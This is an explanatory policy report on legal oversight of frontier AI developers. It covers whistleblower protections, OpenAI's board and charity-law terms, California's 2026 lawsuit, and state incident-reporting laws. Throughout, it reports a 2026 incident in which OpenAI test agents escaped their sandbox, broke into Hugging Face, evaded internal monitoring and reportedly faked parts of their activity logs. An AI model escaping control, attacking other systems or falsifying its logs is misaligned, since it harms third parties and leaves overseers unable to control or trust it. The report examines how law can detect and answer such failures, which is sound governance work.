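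The text of Measure 8.3 fits the engineer's situation well because it concerns systemic risks rather than breaches and has no geographical limit. But the Code lists the absence of retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. If a signatory dismissed the engineer, the AI Office could treat that as evidence against the company, but the engineer could not use the Code to get the job back.

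Staff could also report to the SEC, but AIWI explains that they would be protected only if their information showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders, and that showing a danger to the public would not be enough.

### What the federal bill would change

The federal bill would remove most of the engineer's difficulties. It would protect any employee who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the employee would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill would also ban contracts that waive its protections, including agreements that force workers into private arbitration first.

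An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Double back pay would be a modest cost for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a public jury trial might worry it more.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to urge support. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), the bill was still with that committee in June 2026 and had not advanced since its introduction.

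### Getting a warning to the board

Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 requires a large developer to give its risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each whistleblower monthly on the investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

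The Directive also requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel and an impartial person to follow up reports, but it does not require the reports to reach the board. Under California's SB 53, a warning like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly received would have reached the directors within three months if risk staff had sent it through the anonymous channel. Three months is a long time during a series of tests, and although the directors could not later claim that they had not been told, the law does not oblige them to act.

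Protection against dismissal matters as much as a reporting channel, because a board learns little from a channel that staff are afraid to use. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

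OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff in October 2026 could test these rules if any of those dismissed had already made a protected report. The open letter from three former employees would not count, because SB 53 does not protect statements to the public.

Companies have good reasons to want limits on what staff can disclose. A detailed public account of how a model escaped could help another model escape, and a dismissed employee may exaggerate. The laws partly address these concerns by directing most reports to authorities and keeping them confidential. The Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and it protects people who disclose trade secrets only if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal a breach.

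### Are people using the channels?

The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information on staff disclosures. These reports may provide the first official evidence of how often staff use these protections.

AIWI's own survey suggests some demand for a dedicated place to report concerns. It quotes two anonymous insiders at frontier companies who wanted one, but two quotations are too few to show how many of their colleagues agree. AIWI also notes that people outside the United States received a fifth of the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2021, so some people will report to a foreign regulator, at least when they can receive a reward.

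The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence of whether staff report problems to the AI Office. OpenAI's staff traced the Hugging Face breach to the company's agents only a day or two before the public announcement, which left little time for a tip. The German wiki is a better test, since some OpenAI officials reportedly knew about it for weeks before the public did. However, the office would have had to keep any source at OpenAI confidential, so its silence does not show that nobody reported the problem during those weeks.

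Some failures in 2026 would have gone unreported whatever channels existed. Nobody at Anthropic knew that its test environments were online, and the OpenAI engineers who saw strange traffic in May reportedly did not understand its significance. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders who are unsure whether something is dangerous ask experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. It could have helped the OpenAI engineers if they had been suspicious enough to ask.

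## Charity and company law: the attorneys general and OpenAI's board

The AI Act lets frontier AI developers choose their directors and decide whose interests those directors serve. American charity law is stricter, and it applies to OpenAI because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used that law to set terms for OpenAI's board, which no other public authority has done to a frontier AI developer. A year later both attorneys general were investigating the company, and in November 2026 California sued it, though on different legal grounds.

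### Who can hold a board to its purpose

A charity has no owners, and its directors must use its money and powers loyally and carefully for the purpose set out in its founding documents. Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who neglect their interests, but the people a charity exists to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so the state's attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general has this role because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's has it because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in that state.

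A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, even though they are the people most likely to profit if the company neglects the public. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

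Delaware company law also gives directors a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark standard after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in the Caremark case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and courts have since dismissed most of these claims before trial. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article about companies that adopt AI rather than those that develop it, describes directors' wider duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible but "rarely enforced".

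A few Caremark claims have got further. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Safety is at least as central to a frontier AI developer as to an ice cream maker. But OpenAI's board has a safety committee, so a shareholder would probably have to prove that directors had seen a warning and ignored it. The two employees who reportedly complained about unmonitored tests wrote to executives. Those executives would be more likely defendants than the directors, because Delaware's courts have held since 2023 that executives owe a duty of oversight too. Any damages would go to OpenAI rather than Hugging Face, since the claim would be that the defendants harmed their own company.

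### How the states got their leverage

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and spent its money on causes such as health and education, with no special say over AI safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that this would also have ended nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of OpenAI. They supervise charities, and the charity would no longer have controlled the business.

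Delaware had begun its review that October, when OpenAI's intentions were already in the news, and later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's inquiry lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, which Delaware credits to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. OpenAI did not concede any wrongdoing. In a letter that month answering a petition against the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

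OpenAI's investors wanted it to become a conventional company with ordinary shares, and a lawsuit by either attorney general could have delayed that change for years. This let the states bargain with OpenAI without a new AI law and without having to prove that it had broken an existing law.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Its control comes from a special class of shares called Class N. At the restructuring, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion.

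The main terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware announced similar terms the next day.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares |
| Directors' duty | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns | On other matters they may weigh profit as usual |
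| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release | Whether it can halt an internal test |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director sit only on the Foundation's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, mission or directors' appointment | California gets a warning but no veto |
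| Reporting | Senior company staff are available to meet California's officials every quarter; the company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Nobody has to report incidents |

The rule on directors' duty is the most unusual, because it bars OpenAI's directors from considering profits when they decide a question of safety. An ordinary public benefit corporation may release a slightly risky model because the profits are large. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a director can vote for a release to please investors and give a different reason. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on the states to require written records of the committee's important decisions as they are made.

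The committee's authority covers "model development and deployment", which appears to include models that OpenAI has not released. The AI Act may not cover those. But the only drastic step the memorandum mentions is halting a release, which would not have stopped tests of a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The details are in a board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it a year later. Even if the committee could have halted the tests in July 2026, someone would first have had to tell it about the agents. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, but this does not help if the directors have not been told either.

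The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with the company's other shareholders. The certificate of incorporation lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% in October 2025, so the others would have needed about nine tenths of the remaining shares to remove a director against its wishes, which was unlikely. Such a removal becomes easier each time OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks.

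The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee's judgment about releases, a risk the terms do not address.

If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, California can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the document sets no fines. It can end only if both sides agree in writing, and Bonta reserved all of the state's other rights. California's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact. If OpenAI hid one in 2025, the state could argue that the promise no longer holds. Persuading a court to undo the restructuring would be much harder, because investors have since relied on it.

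### A year under the new structure

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has since advised the US government. His appointment gave the Foundation two directors who do not also sit on the company's board, Christiano and Kolter.

Delaware had asked for exactly that, at least two such directors within a year. California's slightly different wording requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, someone who was on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 should have left the company's board, and nobody did. The difference may be unintentional, and even OpenAI's critics count the term as met.

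Critics complain that it achieved very little. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, reports that nine of the 11 directors on the Foundation's board also sit on the company's. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and suggests that OpenAI chose Christiano partly for publicity during the uproar over Hugging Face.

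The overlap weakens the Foundation most when it has to act against the company. Nine of the people who would decide whether to remove the company's directors are company directors themselves. They must attend annual training on keeping their two roles apart, and one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer. The problem is smaller on safety, because the terms give them the same duty in both roles, but they can still escape that duty by treating a question as commercial. For example, moving staff from monitoring to product development could be treated as a safety question or a commercial one.

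The overlap also has a benefit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about the company. If Helen Toner's account is right, OpenAI's board knew too little about it in 2023. Christiano may have the same problem, since the memorandum gives only the committee's chair, among Foundation directors, the right to observe the company's meetings. A fully separate board would need much stronger rights to information.

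According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company showed a pattern of self-dealing by directors. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Owning shares in a supplier is not itself a breach of duty, particularly if the directors disclose it and leave the decision to others. But most of the company's directors have to be independent, and the board itself decides who qualifies.

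Before OpenAI's planned stock market listing, a coalition wrote to Bonta to ask for an outside valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the present structure protects the nonprofit from such conflicts. Teri Olle, whose group belongs to the coalition, said in the Economic Security Project's announcement that Bonta should "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". OpenAI has answered the broader charge by saying that the nonprofit gains from the company's success. It argued in 2025 that the Foundation, with its shares and warrant, should become the largest single long-term beneficiary. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that OpenAI shortchanged the charity, but it does little to address the worry about safety, because a Foundation that depends on the share price has more to lose from a delay.

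The critics also overstate the terms in one respect. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources, although the *OpenAI Report Card* says it does. Such a requirement would have been useful. The Foundation can ask the company for staff and services that it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the last word if they disagree, but its few part-time directors would have to know what to ask for.

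### From meetings to subpoenas

Most of the states' action against OpenAI in 2026 was unrelated to its board. In June, days after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public, 42 attorneys general opened a consumer protection investigation. New York served the subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects it covered, including advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and internal company policies. OpenAI said that it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating. The investigation began before the Hugging Face breach.

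The same month, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused harm. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* names Altman as a defendant with OpenAI and alleges that both ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. By November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT.

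Several states also wrote to OpenAI in August to demand an explanation of the breach, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called a "complete lack of oversight". California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

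Delaware's subpoena became public on 2 November. In *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Baker (2026) highlights that it came a year after the same office had approved the restructuring. Delaware has more scope than Alabama to question the board, because its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the Foundation's beneficiaries and can examine whether its directors did their duty. For instance, she can ask whether the safety committee knew of the tests and what it did about them. She would not have to show that OpenAI had misled a customer or broken an AI law.

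### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a standard practice in California that lets the state add people or companies later. So far it does not name any director or executive. The state has yet to prove the allegations described below.

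California's central claim is that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them without proper oversight in an environment it knew was flawed. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The state attributes this to an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies.

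The state alleges that the breach was one of many. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it has publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same kinds of incident, since "loss of control" could mean anything from a blocked attempt to reach the internet to a break-in. California says that OpenAI has refused to give details and answered the state's subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

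The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published account on one point. California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm in the company's own network alerted it first. This matters for governance because, in OpenAI's version, its monitoring did work, though a week late.

The lawsuit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is about charities. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state mainly argues under it that OpenAI's assurances about secure, closely monitored testing were misleading. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that many people share, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, so the state has to show that unsafe testing endangers the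 public at large and not only the companies that agents have broken into. California argues that a future escape could threaten anything connected to the internet. OpenAI can respond that the possibility of an accident does not yet amount to a nuisance.

California is asking the court for the following:

- an order to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public
- a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
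- the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of profits from the violations.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in June. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion.

The court order could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor every test, or to give named people the power to stop one, and could punish the company for disobeying. The judge could do this whether or not the model was on the market. The lawsuit also lets California question executives and directors under oath, which the EU's AI Office cannot do. But a trial may be years away, and companies often settle such cases without admitting anything.

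OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the breach, with detailed reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Google have disclosed break-ins of their own. But his reply does not address the allegation specific to OpenAI, that it had warnings and carried on.

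Bonta had spent a year and a half negotiating terms for OpenAI's board but did not sue for breach of them, probably because a breach would have been harder to prove. California would have had to show that directors failed in their duty, which would have required evidence of what they knew, whereas misleading statements are already public. The terms may still have helped. The Foundation is a defendant because it controls the company, and evidence from this case could support a later one about its directors.

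### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was among its largest early donors, had already tried to enforce its charitable purpose by suing in 2024. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his money for a charity and then used it to build a business. American law usually leaves such claims to the attorney general. A donor has no more right than anyone else to direct how a gift is used, unless it came with conditions.

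Musk also brought Bonta into the case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the judge in early 2025 to let him out of it, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from private lawsuits in federal court. He was at the time negotiating with OpenAI over its mission, which was also at issue in the lawsuit. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI tried to involve the states too, urging California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

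The case went to trial in Oakland that spring. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It also did little to settle who may enforce a charity's purpose. The judge had let a donor's claim reach a jury, which most donors' claims do not, but a federal trial court's view of California charity law does not bind California courts. In practice, enforcement remains with the attorneys general.

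Musk's position illustrates why the law limits these claims. He owned a competing AI company, xAI, and would have benefited if a court had stopped OpenAI from raising money. An attorney general has no such interest. But both of these attorneys general are elected politicians with many other cases, and if they decide not to act, hardly anyone else can.

### Companies without a charity in control

The attorneys general could secure the October 2025 terms only because a charity controlled OpenAI and wanted to change its structure, which is not true of any other leading developer.

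Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of its board. The trustees own no shares in the company and are supposed to serve its public mission. In one respect this design is better than OpenAI's, because the board does not choose most of its own members.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, not a charity. According to Anthropic's published description, the company and shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce it. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If the trustees appointed directors who cared only about revenue, or if shareholders abolished the trust, an attorney general would have no obvious way to object on the public's behalf. The arrangement depends on the trustees' judgment and, like OpenAI's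 structure in 2023, on investors' restraint.

Public benefit corporation status adds little protection of its own. xAI had that status in Nevada and dropped it in 2024 without announcing the change, which became widely known only the following year.

Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary companies whose directors have no public mission to uphold. Founders hold most of the votes at both, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Shareholders can sue directors under the Caremark standard, and Meta's shareholders have done so with some success. They accused the directors of failing to make the company obey a federal privacy order, and the defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. A similar case about AI would be easier to bring if the company had broken a specific legal duty, because courts rarely hold directors liable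 for taking lawful business risks, even foolish ones. New AI laws could therefore strengthen shareholders' claims as a side effect.

The laws behind California's lawsuit, by contrast, apply to any company doing business in the state. Bonta could bring the same claims against Anthropic or Google if he thought they had misled the public about their testing. He could ask a court to change how they run their tests, but he would have no say over who sits on their boards.

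## Rules in the United States and Britain

The AI Act sets legal duties for frontier AI developers and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. California and New York instead require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. Britain has no law aimed at these companies and relies on their cooperation. The US Congress is considering several bills but has not yet passed one.

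The American approach starts from the view that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, says that making rules too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices, and the state is supposed to check the companies' claims about those practices.

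### California: companies write their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model they release and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face penalties under the law.

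The computation threshold could go out of date quickly because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. The European Commission can classify a model below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk, but in California only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them every year, starting by January 2027.

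A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. Another topic is the risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

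The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", and what "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the framework. SB 53 does not specify those practices, and an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly noted that it prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could write that its chief executive makes every decision, and the state would have little basis for objecting. The EU's Code of Practice would require the same company to explain why nobody independent of research and products was checking the risks.

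SB 53 is stricter than the EU AI Act about a company's own promises, because failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. Suppose OpenAI's framework stated that staff must pause any test after a serious alarm. If staff let a test continue, California would only have to prove that OpenAI broke that rule, while the AI Office would have to show that the lapse breached Article 55 or a commitment in the Code.

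This gives companies a reason to promise little or to be vague. Publication partly counters this, since journalists and competitors can read the framework. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A dispute over OpenAI's recent models could test how strictly California enforces these promises. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 even though nobody was harmed. The group could check for the assessments only because they were supposed to be public. Outsiders have no similar way to find out that a company has ignored its own rule about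 alarms.

The law's main weakness is that it gives the state little ability to verify companies' claims. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis of that draft, but the law as passed does not require them. The state receives summaries of risk assessments rather than the test results behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for it to check the summaries. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's protections for whistleblowers partly make up for the lack of verification.

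Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, compared with 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company under the AI Act. Outside its whistleblower rules, SB 53 also does not provide for court orders requiring a company to change its practices, which may be one reason California sued OpenAI in November under older laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

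New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's law, SB 53. The text published by the New York State Senate differs from SB 53 mainly in how the state supervises companies.

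| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, released or running at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
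| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting rules | No general power | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Like California, New York requires a published framework and quarterly summaries of assessments of internal use, and its law also uses the phrase "internal governance practices". But New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's attorney general could therefore object more easily to a vague framework.

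The choice of regulator could matter more than the law's wording. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to asking who in a company is responsible for a risk. Unlike a European bank supervisor, it cannot reject an unsuitable director under the RAISE Act, but its new office can write rules requiring more information, including after an incident. Developers fund the office in proportionate shares, so it depends less on the state budget than the AI Office does on the EU budget.

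Large developers also have to file a statement with the office every two years and whenever the facts in it change materially. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, so OpenAI would have to name the investors with the most leverage over its board. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of at least 50%, so OpenAI's planned stock market listing would probably end that disclosure.

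### The Hugging Face breach under state law

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's live systems in July 2026, but OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this to any American state. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, explain why. California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law called SB 315, all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It has to be one of the following:

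- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The breach did not fit the first three, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The fourth requires no injury, but the deception must take place outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

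Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might satisfy the condition about testing, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests meant to bring out deceptive behaviour, and it applies only to the fourth category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion by reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

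They were less sure that there had been deception. When they wrote in July, it was possible that the agents had used every available means to solve their task without hiding anything. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, METR's report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before the report.

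Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited harm falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm somewhat. The best reply is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, though without the damage that the definition also requires. A court could reasonably decide either way, so the condition is a poor basis for a duty that companies must act on within days.

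The larger problem is that a company often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated, yet the report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even if nobody has been harmed. They accept that a longer list would bring in more trivial reports, as long as each report takes little work.

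SB 53 and the RAISE Act currently require an incident report to include only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A paragraph would be enough. OpenAI's first public announcement on 21 July contained more than the laws require. The company would not have had to tell California about the alarm of 27 June, say who had advised against stopping the test, or disclose what its leaders knew when they restarted testing. The EU's Code, by comparison, requires signatories to follow up their first report with an analysis of the causes.

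Deadlines would have made little difference to OpenAI's reporting of the breach. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 19 or 20 July, so California's 15 days would have run until early August, long after it had disclosed the attack publicly. Deadlines could have mattered more after the alarm of 27 June. If a model's attempt to evade monitoring inside OpenAI's network had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June and California's on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. New York's period also starts when a company learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its decision on how to classify an event. Even so, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no reason to stop the test, so they are unlikely to have considered reporting the alarm to a regulator.

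### Attempts to strengthen California's law

A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by covering models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

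This would have covered Hugging Face, but probably not the German wiki, which anyone can edit, or the agents' movements inside OpenAI's own network in June. Those earlier events were the ones that could have served as a warning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, nevertheless welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

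The request arrived in the last days of the legislative session. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before. A governor can direct state agencies, but generally needs a statute to impose new duties on companies.

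The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The claim is plausible, though he has an interest in making it. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and did not require deception. The state would still have had to show that the model's behavior increased the risk of critical harm. The audits might also have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the breach.

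### Proposals in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills. Buie-Moltz describes their main provisions in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The shutdown requirement would have changed little at OpenAI, which could have stopped its tests in June but chose not to. The emergency authority would be a bigger change because it would let someone outside the company order a halt. But officials can use it only if they know about the danger, and OpenAI itself did not connect the attack to its agents until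 about a week after it ended.

The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines risk-management requirements, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments. Of the two bills, it offers more on internal governance. Its audits could test whether a company's procedures work in practice, a check that SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz in an interview that he feared companies would hide problems if reporting them could automatically lead to penalties or shutdowns. This objection applies more strongly to the Kill Switch Act than to the FRONTIER Act. Congress could address it by protecting companies that report promptly, but it would also need to penalize concealment, because a company with a release deadline has reasons to stay silent even when no regulator can shut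 it down.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let federal regulators demand a model's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which company to ask.

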